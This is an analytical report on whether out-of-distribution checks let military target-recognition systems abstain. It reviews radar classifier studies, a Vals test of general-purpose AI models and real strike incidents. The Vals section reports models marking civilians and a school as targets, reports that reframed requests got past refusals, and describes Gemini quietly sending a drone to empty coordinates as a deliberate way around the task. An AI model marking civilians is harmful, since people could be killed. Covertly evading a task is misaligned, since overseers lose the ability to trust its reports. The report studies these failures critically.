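Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from the echoes that a moving aircraft collects. A vehicle in a SAR image looks very different from one in a photograph, typically appearing as a patch of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Real SAR images are expensive to collect, so developers often add simulated ones to their training sets. A weapon trained this way is subject to covariate shift from its first use, because the real sensor's images differ from the simulated ones.

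In November 2025, Rainey and colleagues used this situation to ask whether an OOD check flags the images that a classifier gets wrong. If it did, a force could use the flags to judge whether its weapon still worked in a new place, without knowing any correct labels.

### Training on simulated radar images

The training set contained 806 simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, seen from about 15 degrees above the horizon. The researchers trained 50 copies of one small network, which differed only in their random starting weights. They also added heavy random noise to the training images. At the best noise level, this raised accuracy on a set of real radar images from between 11 and 26 percent to between 73 and 92 percent. The researchers presume that the noise makes the classifier less sensitive to the background and to individual pixels.

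The OOD check was the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier. It compared the features of each new image with those of noisy simulated images, and the researchers set the threshold to refuse 1 percent of these simulated images. The table gives the range across four networks that they studied closely and chose to include both the weakest and the best on real images.

| Images | Number | Share flagged | Share classified correctly |
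|---|---|---|---|
| New simulated images, with noise | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images, without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images, similar angle | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images, about 30 degrees | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |

The check flagged every photograph and every noise image, but neither kind looks like a radar image. The study included no radar images of vehicles outside the ten types, so the perfect score is no evidence that the check would flag an unfamiliar vehicle such as a harvester.

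Of the 1,345 clean simulated images, 806 were the originals to which the researchers had added noise to make the training set. The classifiers recognised the clean images well, but the check flagged between about half and nine tenths of them because its reference set held only noisy images. With all four networks, real images at a similar angle produced fewer flags but more mistakes. A commander who compared the two sets by their flags would therefore have trusted the classifiers more on the real images, where they were less accurate.

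This result can occur because a nearest-neighbour check measures how far an image's features lie from stored examples, while the label depends on which side of the classifier's boundary they fall. Suppose each image's features were a compass direction, with the stored tanks between 350 and 10 degrees, the stored troop carriers between 50 and 70, and the boundary at 30. A clean image of a tank at 320 degrees is 30 degrees from the nearest stored example, so the check flags it, but the classifier still labels it a tank. A real image of a carrier at 8 degrees falls among the stored tanks, so the check accepts it, but the classifier wrongly labels it a tank.

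### Flagged and unflagged images

Among the real images, the flags gave some indication of whether a network was right. Rainey and colleagues report how often each network was right about flagged and unflagged images, so one can count the errors the check would have prevented and the correct answers it would have withheld. The figures below are for the 1,345 real images at the familiar angle.

| Network | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers refused | Right answers refused | Error rate among accepted images |
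|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 417 (31.0%) | 194 | 212 | 23.7% |
| B | 271 (20.1%) | 128 | 280 | 15.3% |
| C | 254 (18.9%) | 59 | 154 | 17.2% |
| D | 172 (12.8%) | 96 | 336 | 8.3% |

In network D, the most accurate, the check stopped 96 of 172 mistakes. Refusing the same number of images at random would have stopped about 55. But the check also refused 336 correct answers, three and a half for every mistake it stopped, and one in twelve of the images it accepted was still misclassified. These mistakes are confusions among ten known vehicle types, and some might not matter to a commander, so the table doesn't measure the rate of wrongful engagements.

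The trade-off was far worse on the clean simulated images. With network D, the check rejected 1,135 correct answers to stop 83 wrong ones. Network B was wrong on 17 percent of the images that passed the check, but on only 8 percent of those it flagged.

False refusals are a separate problem. The researchers set the threshold to refuse 1 percent of familiar images, and it refused 1.3 to 1.6 percent of new images of the same kind, close to the intended rate. On real images of the same vehicles at nearly the same angle, it refused 16 to 32 percent. A developer who had only simulated data and promised a commander that the check would wrongly refuse one good target in a hundred could have been wrong by a factor of thirty. Resetting the threshold on real images would correct the rate for those images, but the next change of sensor or season could make it wrong again.

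The researchers then checked whether, among all 50 networks, those with fewer flags on a dataset were also more accurate on it. For real images at the familiar angle, the correlation was 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance but means that the share of flags accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in accuracy between networks. The correlation was 0.26 for the clean simulated images, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and 0.02 for the steeper view.

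The steeper view deserves a closer look, because a weapon can easily approach from an angle that its developers did not cover. Raising the viewpoint from about 15 to about 30 degrees shortens the shadow and changes the pattern of bright points. Across the 50 networks, average accuracy on these images ran from 10.5 to 95.6 percent, although only the random starting weights differed. Nothing in the training data could have told the developers which network they had. Nor could the flags, which covered more than 80 percent of the images with each of the four networks and were most frequent with network D, the most accurate of the four. The check correctly registered that the view had changed, but gave no clue as to which networks could cope with the change. (Only 5 to 21 images per network passed the check, too few for their accuracy to mean much.)

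Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection cannot serve as a proxy for a model's performance. They distinguish in-distribution data from "in-task" data, on which the classifier reaches whatever accuracy the user requires. If a classifier generalises well, many out-of-distribution images will be in-task. They also tried a different measure, based on how well two groups of features separate, and report similar results, but leave the details to a later publication.

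The study tested one check with one kind of network and one reference set, and a better-chosen reference set would probably have removed many of the false alarms on clean images. The researchers also tuned the noise level on some of the same real images they later reported results for, an advantage a developer may not have in the field. Even so, the study seems right to conclude that the rate of flags, whether low or high, is not enough to show whether a weapon is working in a new region. To find that out, somebody has to collect images there, establish what each one shows, and compare that with the weapon's answers.

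### Vehicle types missing from the training data

In the US Air Force Research Laboratory study *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) tested the case that Rainey and colleagues left out, in which the radar sees a vehicle of an unknown type. Inkawhich used real radar images of ten vehicle types. In each run, the classifier learned seven types chosen at random, and the other three served as unfamiliar objects. Inkawhich averaged the results over 250 runs.

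The classifier had only 1 to 25 labelled images of each type, as might happen with equipment an enemy has just introduced. To compensate, Inkawhich first trained a larger network to extract features, using about 100,000 unlabelled radar images. Nine in ten of these showed ship-like objects, and none showed the vehicles used in the test. The small classifier then learned to sort the resulting features into the seven types.

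One version of this small classifier learned from the labelled vehicles alone, while the other also used the 100,000 unlabelled images as examples of outliers. The OOD score was the maximum softmax confidence at a high temperature. The table gives the AUROC in percent with 25 labelled images per type.

| Unfamiliar images | Trained on vehicles only | Trained with sample outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of the three withheld types | 81.7 | 84.0 |
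| Simulated radar images, roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Simulated radar images, grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |

An AUROC of 21.3 percent, where guessing would score 50, means that random noise received a higher confidence than a real image of a known vehicle almost four times in five. Inkawhich calls this behaviour surprising and leaves it for later study, but it fits the earlier theorem about networks that grow more confident far from their training data. Developers couldn't fix the problem by reversing the score, because confidence correctly tended to be lower for withheld vehicles than for known ones.

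Training on outliers almost eliminated the failure on noise and digits, even though the outliers were mostly ships. The gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, for the withheld vehicles, which are the inputs a weapon is most likely to attack by mistake. The benefit was also narrow in the photographic experiments.

If the scores of known and withheld types followed bell curves of equal width, a result of 84.0 percent would mean that a check that refused 20 percent of known vehicles would catch about 71 percent of the withheld ones. A check that refused only 5 percent of known vehicles would catch about 41 percent of the withheld ones and accept the rest as familiar. The 84.0 percent result is close to the best for near objects on ImageNet, although the classifier had only seven types to learn. This gives little reason to expect that a short list of military classes makes detection easy.

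Detection of withheld vehicle types also depended strongly on the number of labelled images per known type. With one image per type, the version trained on outliers had an AUROC of 56.0 percent on withheld types, hardly better than guessing. With ten, it reached 76.2 percent. Performance on noise and simulated images barely changed over the same range. A force that added a new enemy vehicle to its classifier using only a few images would therefore have a system that could still flag noise and simulated images but was poor at flagging unfamiliar vehicles.

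The simulated images show objects outside the seven types, but they also come from a simulator, whereas the withheld vehicles were imaged by the same real sensor as the known ones. The detector may therefore have been reacting partly to the simulation, as the nearest-neighbour check did in the study by Rainey and colleagues. The lower figure, for the withheld vehicles, is the better indication of how well the detector tells one vehicle from another.

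Inkawhich also reports a trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalising to new conditions. A plausible reason is that a classifier trained to be unsure about everything unlike its examples will also be unsure about a known tank seen from an unusual angle. With 25 images per type and a test angle of 30 degrees, a classifier for four types was slightly less accurate with outlier training (81.0 percent) than without it (82.0 percent). The angle made a much larger difference. With outlier training, accuracy was 93.8 percent at 15 degrees, even on the harder task of distinguishing five types.

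### Small and ageing datasets

Both radar studies rely on the same real images, from MSTAR, whose standard description dates from 1998. The simulated counterpart that Rainey and colleagues used appeared in 2019 and copies MSTAR's vehicles and sensor settings. Researchers have kept using MSTAR because so little else is public. Even the pool that Inkawhich assembled from eight other public sources is nearly all ships.

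The collections are also small. The ten-type set has 1,345 real images, or about 135 per vehicle type, while ImageNet has more than a thousand training photographs per class. Its images cover 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle. The steep-angle set has 114 images of two types. Both studies used small images already cropped around each object, so they did not test the detection stage.

Test sets of this size limit what even a perfect result could prove. If a classifier made no mistakes on 114 independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. For 1,345 images the limit is 0.2 percent, but neighbouring views of the same vehicle are hardly independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testing on these images also cannot show how a classifier treats buses, tractors or ambulances. A developer would have to collect images of those with the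 weapon's own radar. Deliberate deception by an opponent weakens detectors further, and neither study tested for it.

Armed forces may hold much larger private collections of images, and their detectors may do better than the published ones. Outsiders cannot check this, and the public evidence gives no reason to assume it.

### General-purpose models asked to find targets

General-purpose AI models that take in both text and images are trained on far more kinds of object than a radar classifier, and they can label an image as unclear or as containing no target. This might make them better at abstaining.

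In November 2026 the San Francisco company Vals, which evaluates AI models, published a test of how they respond to requests for military targets. The Albanian news report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, from Albeu, gives the fullest description. Vals tested 14 models, including three each from Anthropic and OpenAI, two from Google, and others from SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

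The first experiment used some real drone footage and about 200 camera views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones in a computer-generated battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine. The researchers asked the models to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report, describes nearly 400 simulations, with images containing civilians and civilian infrastructure. A separate NDTV article describes frames released by Vals in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 boxed ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

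Another experiment used real satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in southern Iran, where a wall has for years separated a primary school from a neighboring military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026. Vals asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, a response counted against the model if its box covered the school building or its marked point fell within the building's outline.

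The table gives results for the plain requests. The first column of figures is the share of responses to drone images that marked at least one target of any kind, right or wrong.

| Model | Marked any target in drone images | Marked the school in satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 69% |
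| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 0% |

The school figures come from few trials. Opus 5.5 marked the building in 22 of 32, which is compatible with a true rate between about 51 and 82 percent. No marks in 32 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. These ranges cover only chance variation in repeated answers about one place, so they don't measure how often a model would mark a different school beside a different barracks.

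The differences between models are too large to be noise. Kimi and DeepSeek marked something in the drone images slightly more often than Opus 5.5 but marked the school about half as often, so readiness to answer doesn't fully explain the differences. It is hard to conclude more because Vals measured whether the models would pick targets. As NDTV points out, it didn't measure whether the targets were correct or the choices lawful. A model that boxed only armoured vehicles could have a high figure in the first column.

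The wording of the task also matters. A request to find the military targets in an image implies that there are some, and in the satellite experiment the researchers sometimes asked for up to three. A model that accepts this has to choose from whatever is visible. If the researchers had first asked whether the image contained a lawful target, and offered "unclear" as an answer, the rates might have been quite different. That wording would also be closer to what a careful weapon designer would write.

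Vals tested commercial models, not weapons. The Pentagon has access to versions adapted for government, and the researchers left out legal checks, existing targeting procedures and human oversight. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that the models usually rejected requests to make the strike decision itself, and that they could not easily steer a drone in real time because they are too slow, and too large for its computer. Channel 24's *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian report, cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that the Pentagon does not currently use the most advanced models directly in autonomous weapons.

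The companies that responded mostly cited their rules. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the examples clearly broke the company's rules and that it bans users who do such things. In IBTimes UK, the company also conceded that the results were unacceptable and said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it prohibits these uses and is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google's spokesperson told Bloomberg that its models are not designed or intended for such purposes. xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond, and the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report.

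### Refusal and doubt

The low figures for OpenAI's models do not necessarily show the restraint that a weapon ought to have, because a model may decline to mark a target for two different reasons. It may refuse because its developers trained it not to help with attacks, or it may abstain because the image leaves the object's identity in doubt. Refusal depends on what the user asks for, so it should be the same whether the image shows a clear tank or a smudge. A system that abstains based on the evidence about each object should decline to mark the smudge but still identify the tank.

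Refusal and abstention affect the error rate differently. Suppose a model would mislabel 20 of 100 objects. If it refuses 90 of the requests under a general rule, regardless of which objects they concern, about 2 of its 10 remaining answers will be wrong, so the error rate is still about 20 percent. If it instead withholds 30 answers because it is uncertain, and those include 15 of the 20 mistakes, then 5 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or about 7 percent. Refusal reduces mistakes here only because the model answers fewer requests, while abstention also lowers selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives.

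To tell them apart, a tester would keep the request fixed and vary the evidence, for example by hiding more and more of a vehicle whose identity the tester knows. The system should abstain more often as the view gets worse, and its remaining answers should stay accurate. The Vals figures don't allow this comparison because they don't include error rates for individual objects at different levels of clarity.

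The results point mostly to refusal as the reason the three OpenAI models never marked the school at first. When the researchers reframed the request, refusals fell sharply and these models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials. The photographs contained the same evidence about the building as before, so doubt about what it was can't be the main explanation for the earlier results.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Vals gave the models more than 30 rounds of surveillance images, and whenever a model reported a person, the next image showed the same place after a simulated strike. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round, GPT-6.1 Sol in the ninth and Claude Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth, while five other models continued to the end. In a reply quoted by NDTV, Opus 5.5 wrote that it stopped because its answers seemed to be confirming strikes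 on people. It expressed no uncertainty about whether the images contained people. In a variant where the model could steer the drone, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon sent it only to empty coordinates. An observer might think the system had found no valid target, but Albeu describes this as a deliberate way around the task.

Refusal rates can also change greatly between versions. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of responses to satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent, according to NDTV. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent over the same period. The researchers attribute Anthropic's change to a January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's question about this. If the researchers are right, the company changed how often its models refuse without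 changing how well they recognise a school.

A military customer would have to remove most refusals, because a targeting system that refuses to look for targets is useless to it. Channel 24 notes that nobody knows whether the companies' new safeguards will extend to military use. Once the refusals are gone, the school's protection would depend on the models' uncertainty about the building, which the Vals experiments don't measure.

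Vals itself considers the use of general-purpose models to label large amounts of battlefield video a more immediate danger than live targeting. Developers could use those labels to train classifiers small enough to fit on a drone, and Albeu notes that these classifiers would inherit any systematic mistakes. An OOD check would not catch a mistake of this kind. If the labelling model marks ambulances as military vehicles, pictures of ambulances enter the training set under the wrong label. The drone's check then compares an ambulance in the field with those pictures, classes it as similar to the training data, and allows the attack to go ahead.

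## Weapons in service and accident reports

Armed forces have used weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists as examples the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Aegis naval combat system, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle an area while they search it. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace why an input led to a particular output.

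A weapon can hold fire without any OOD check. According to a Red Cross description in Outlook India, autonomous weapons use sensors to detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and compare them with a predefined target profile. Designers can make a munition destroy itself if nothing matches the profile before its time or fuel runs out. The munition then holds fire because it found no match, without detecting that any object was unfamiliar, although from outside this looks like abstention.

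### Why "no match" does not mean "unfamiliar"

Suppose a munition's profile for a tank specifies a length of 6 to 8 metres, a width of 3 to 4 metres, and an engine at least 20 degrees warmer than the ground. A house, a cow and a motorcycle do not match. A combine harvester 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, with a hot engine, matches even if the designers never thought about harvesters. The profile contains no information about which other objects share these features.

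A munition of this kind can attack objects that are unfamiliar to its designers. It can also spare a familiar target, such as a tank that fails to match because its engine is cold.

Matching has one advantage over an ordinary classifier if every part of the profile has an upper and a lower limit. An object far outside those limits can't match, whereas a neural network may become more confident far from its training data. But the temperature rule above has no upper limit, so a burning vehicle would easily satisfy it.

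Self-destruction also protects people only if the munition finds no false match before its time runs out. Suppose one civilian vehicle in a thousand fits the target profile, and the munition searches an area that the enemy's tanks have already left, so any match is false. If it examines 200 vehicles, and the matches are independent, it has an 18 percent chance of attacking one of them. If it examines only 50, the chance is about 5 percent. When no real target is present, a short search may therefore do more to prevent a wrongful attack than the self-destruct mechanism does.

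Some newer weapons leave the choice of target to a person. Outlook India describes Ukrainian interceptor drones for which the operator selects an incoming drone and gives the order to engage, after which the system can guide itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian unmanned systems recognise targets at an average range of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. At 50 metres per second, a drone would reach a target 1 kilometre away in 20 seconds. An OOD check on a weapon with an operator-selected target would have less to do, because a person has already identified the object. It would mainly need to detect whether the lock had shifted to something else.

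US planners have also considered relying on location instead of recognition. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument people made to her about a war at sea. Once commercial ships had had time to leave a defined area, the force would treat everything still in it as hostile, even if its algorithms could detect a vessel but not identify it. This is the opposite of abstention, because the weapon would attack an object it couldn't recognise. The plan would be safe only if no civilians remained in the area, and an OOD check that refused to attack unidentified ships would defeat the plan's purpose.

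### The Air Force trial of 2021

The best-known example of a military classifier that was confident and wrong comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2021) reports that testers first gave an experimental program one sensor's slanted view of a single surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a second sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program's accuracy on the new data was about 25 percent and its confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

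A gap of 65 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would make a confidence threshold useless. If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the break-even probability is 0.90, so this level of confidence would be just high enough to permit an attack. If only a quarter of the attacks were correct and the rest wrongful, the average value of an attack would be −6.5B, where B is the benefit of a correct engagement. The trial doesn't show that this would happen, because some of the errors may have been missed missiles, which a weapon would not attack.

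An OOD check would probably have flagged the new images, since both the sensor and the angle had changed. A much simpler rule, holding fire unless the sensor type and viewing angle are both on an approved list, would also have worked. The OOD check would not have measured how far accuracy had fallen, a limitation shared by the flags on steeper radar views in the experiments by Rainey and colleagues.

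The evidence consists of a general's brief description of one experimental program, which does not give the number of images or the kinds of error. Later accounts have also made the test sound more like combat than it was. Air Force Times describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test in which the program received data from a second sensor. The case illustrates overconfidence under covariate shift well, but it is poor evidence of how often current systems fail in this way.

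### Project Maven away from the desert

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and proposes targets to people. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon, but its recognition software has had to work in several very different regions.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, compares the system with human analysts and notes that its training data came mostly from deserts. Manson has since published a book about Project Maven, and she gave figures for other regions in an interview with The Wire China. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and describes the project's early use in Somalia. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, more favourable figure, which it attributes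 to Defense One.

| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First week of combat trials | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and building types | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
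| Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |

The two early results could both be true, because "accuracy" can refer to different measures. Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 other objects as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong. The first rate may matter most to a commander who wants to miss as few enemies as possible, but the second matters more for an autonomous weapon, because each false detection could lead to an attack. None of the published figures includes enough detail to calculate both rates.

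For the same reason, the low scores in Ukraine don't show how dangerous a weapon using that software would have been. Manson says the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks, or objects in snow. A weapon that overlooked tanks in snow would fail militarily without attacking anybody. One that mistook snow-covered farm machinery for tanks could kill civilians. Both errors would lower an accuracy score, but an OOD check would help only with the second.

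The algorithms also couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off. An OOD check may not flag a wreck, because it still has a tank's tracks and hull. A strike on a wreck would waste the weapon and endanger anyone sheltering behind the wreck or trying to rescue its crew. Developers who foresee the problem can collect pictures of wrecks and make them a separate class, which is probably better than relying on the check to flag them.

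Analysts could see that the software was failing because they could compare its output with the images. The Americans then collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. Scores began to recover, but this took time. According to Kraus, by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, including 267 on one day.

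Maven's early history also shows a practical difficulty with checking one image at a time. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the first algorithms examined each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off. Operators found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. A check that judged each frame separately could likewise lead a weapon to accept a vehicle in one frame and refuse it in the next. Designers would have to decide how many frames must agree, and for how long.

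More recent work has concentrated on ships. In 2023, the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and developers later demonstrated an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. An OOD check might detect the obscured view, but a second lens would let the boat continue tracking. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the US drones she investigated. Her accounts, which are newer than the Air Force trial, suggest that changed conditions remained a problem for military recognition software well after 2021.

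### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes two of these incidents, drawing on a 2017 study by John Hawley. In the first, involving a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire without a deliberate human step. In the second incident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the change automatically started an engagement. According to Hawley, the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

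Patriot's rules did not come from training data, so the system had no training distribution in the sense used for a neural network. Engineers could still have built a wrapper that compared each radar track with recordings of earlier ones. It might well have accepted the Tornado, because friendly aircraft were common in that airspace and their tracks would have been in the recordings. The battery needed a reliable way to tell friend from enemy, which a check for familiarity does not provide.

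A novelty check would probably have done little about the second accident either. The immediate cause was that ready status led to automatic fire, and a check could have prevented the launch only if it happened to flag the aircraft. Requiring a separate command to fire would have stopped the launch whatever the radar track looked like. More time would also have helped in both cases. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's answer.

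### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran. Arab News reports at least 168 dead, most of them children. The US has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data, and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The first statement is about the campaign in general, the second is a claim by one party to the war, and neither explains how the school became a target.

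Press reports have pointed to outdated data as a possible cause of the strike on the school. If they are right, the error was in the record of what the building was used for, and an OOD check on the image would probably not have prevented the strike. The school stood next to a military compound, and from above it could look like an ordinary building of a kind that appears in many training images. A weapon guided to coordinates might not have examined the building at all, so an OOD check would have had no image to score.

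Two other safeguards fit this failure better. One is a limit on the age of intelligence, so that the system does not pass on a site as a target unless someone has confirmed its use within a set period. The other is to compare a recent image with the older one in the target file. A new wall, separate entrance or playground would then be a reason to look again, even though these are familiar objects, because the image is compared with an earlier one of the same site rather than with the training data as a whole, as in an OOD check. The comparison would fail if the building's use had changed without visible signs, or if the older image already showed the changes and analysts had misread them.

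The tempo of the campaign makes such checks more important. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds or less, although planners may have vetted many of them long before. Software can check the date on a file much faster than that, but a person may need hours to find out what a building is now used for, so the limit would work only if commanders accepted delays on some targets.

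In the Vals test, general-purpose models marked this school on satellite photographs. The test shows that software can make such a mistake, but it is not evidence that software made it in February.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and specialists believe the drone was Russian and chose its target without an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside such drones. One was unencrypted, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of target the software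 could recognise.

On this account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software selects an object there. The target was probably propane tanks. According to Meduza, both armies had until now used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects its own target, because it could be following a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, but it reached the public through Ukrainian experts, who belong to one side of the war. The American reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. The reporters did not publish pictures of the wreckage from the drone that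 killed the three people. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. Russia was probably testing such drones in the area, but it is somewhat less certain that the fatal drone was choosing its own target when it crashed.

An OOD check on the target would probably have made no difference. If the developers had trained the software to look for propane tanks, a propane tank would have been familiar and should have received a low OOD score. The drone also never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. This suggests that steering or obstacle avoidance failed, which a check on the chosen target doesn't cover.

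A drone expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita said the drone's software was trained in virtual reality. If so, every real image was a case of covariate shift, as real images were for the radar classifiers trained on simulated ones. A strict check on the whole scene might then have made the drone abstain over Zaporizhzhia. But without an antenna, the drone could not have contacted an operator, and it would still have been carrying explosives over a city.

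Intent matters more here than in the other cases. Local officials cited by Rzeczpospolita say the drones' targets included petrol stations, fuel dispensers and propane tanks as well as military objects. If a force wants to hit those objects, its developers will put them in the training set, and the out-of-distribution check will treat them as valid targets. The force could also loosen the threshold or omit the check. Abstention can reduce mistakes by people trying to avoid civilian harm, but it doesn't prevent deliberate attacks on civilian objects.

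### Autonomous attacks reported by Ukraine

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten of his company's drones had attacked in a "Terminator" mode, without a human in the loop. Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* dates the attack to a single test in 2024. The drones had no live video link in the final phase, and later reconnaissance found a truck destroyed and "a couple" of Russian soldiers dead. The account comes from the manufacturer, who has a commercial interest in showing that the drones work.

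The reported test is also hard to reconcile with other statements. According to Air Force Times, Kokhanovskyy's company, Aero Center, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator. Ukrainian officials have said that doctrine bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. The companies may have been describing their normal products and the test may have been an exception, but in that case "always" is too strong.

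Ukraine has since acknowledged further tests. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has used fully autonomous systems against fuel storage sites and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that its former defence minister said these tests had killed no civilians. He may be right, but his statement doesn't include how many flights there were or how many civilians the drones encountered. Even if all ten "Terminator" drones had attacked only soldiers and military vehicles, the true rate of wrongful engagements per drone could be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence, treating the drones as independent trials).

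The test also doesn't show whether any drones abstained. If two drones attacked and eight did not, the eight may have seen civilians and held fire, seen nothing, overlooked soldiers in plain view, or crashed. Reconnaissance teams can count bodies and burnt vehicles afterwards, but they can't distinguish between these possibilities without recordings from the drones.

### The attacks that did not happen

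News reports and incident databases record failures, which leave wreckage and witnesses, but omit nearly all the cases in which a check correctly stopped an attack, because these may leave no trace. A family in a bus may never learn that a munition examined them and flew on. If the munition then destroys itself, it also destroys the best record of its decision.

Counting accidents cannot show how well a check works, because accident reports leave out the attacks it stopped. Suppose two fleets each have four accident reports, all for wrongly attacking a civilian vehicle. In the first fleet, the classifier mistook 200 civilian vehicles for targets and the check stopped 196 of the attacks, or 98 percent. In the second, the classifier made only five such mistakes and the check stopped one, or 20 percent.

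Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* states that automated warning systems can pause engagements when they detect risk factors, such as civilians passing through or the symbols on humanitarian sites. It gives no figures for correct pauses, false alarms, or attacks that the system should have paused but didn't.

Accounts of failures can become distorted as they pass from one publication to another. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database entry *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a drone independently selected and struck a petrol station, in one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. In more detailed accounts, operators chose the station, the software was meant to choose an object there, and the drone missed. A researcher counting database entries would record a mistake in target selection, although the drone reportedly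 crashed because a building was in the way.

Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that some of the Russian drones had failed to detonate. This suggests a faulty fuze or detonator, but a munition that disarmed itself after rejecting a target could look much the same on the ground. Investigators would need the drone's stored record of its decisions, if there is one, to tell the two apart.

An intact drone could still provide much better evidence than an accident report. Investigators who can run its software could show it images of propane tanks, buses, ambulances and farm machinery, in clear weather and in snow, and record when it selects a target and when it abstains. They would know the correct answer for every image, so they could count correct abstentions as well as mistaken selections. The results would come from a weapon that had actually been used, though they would apply only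 to that version of the software and those images.

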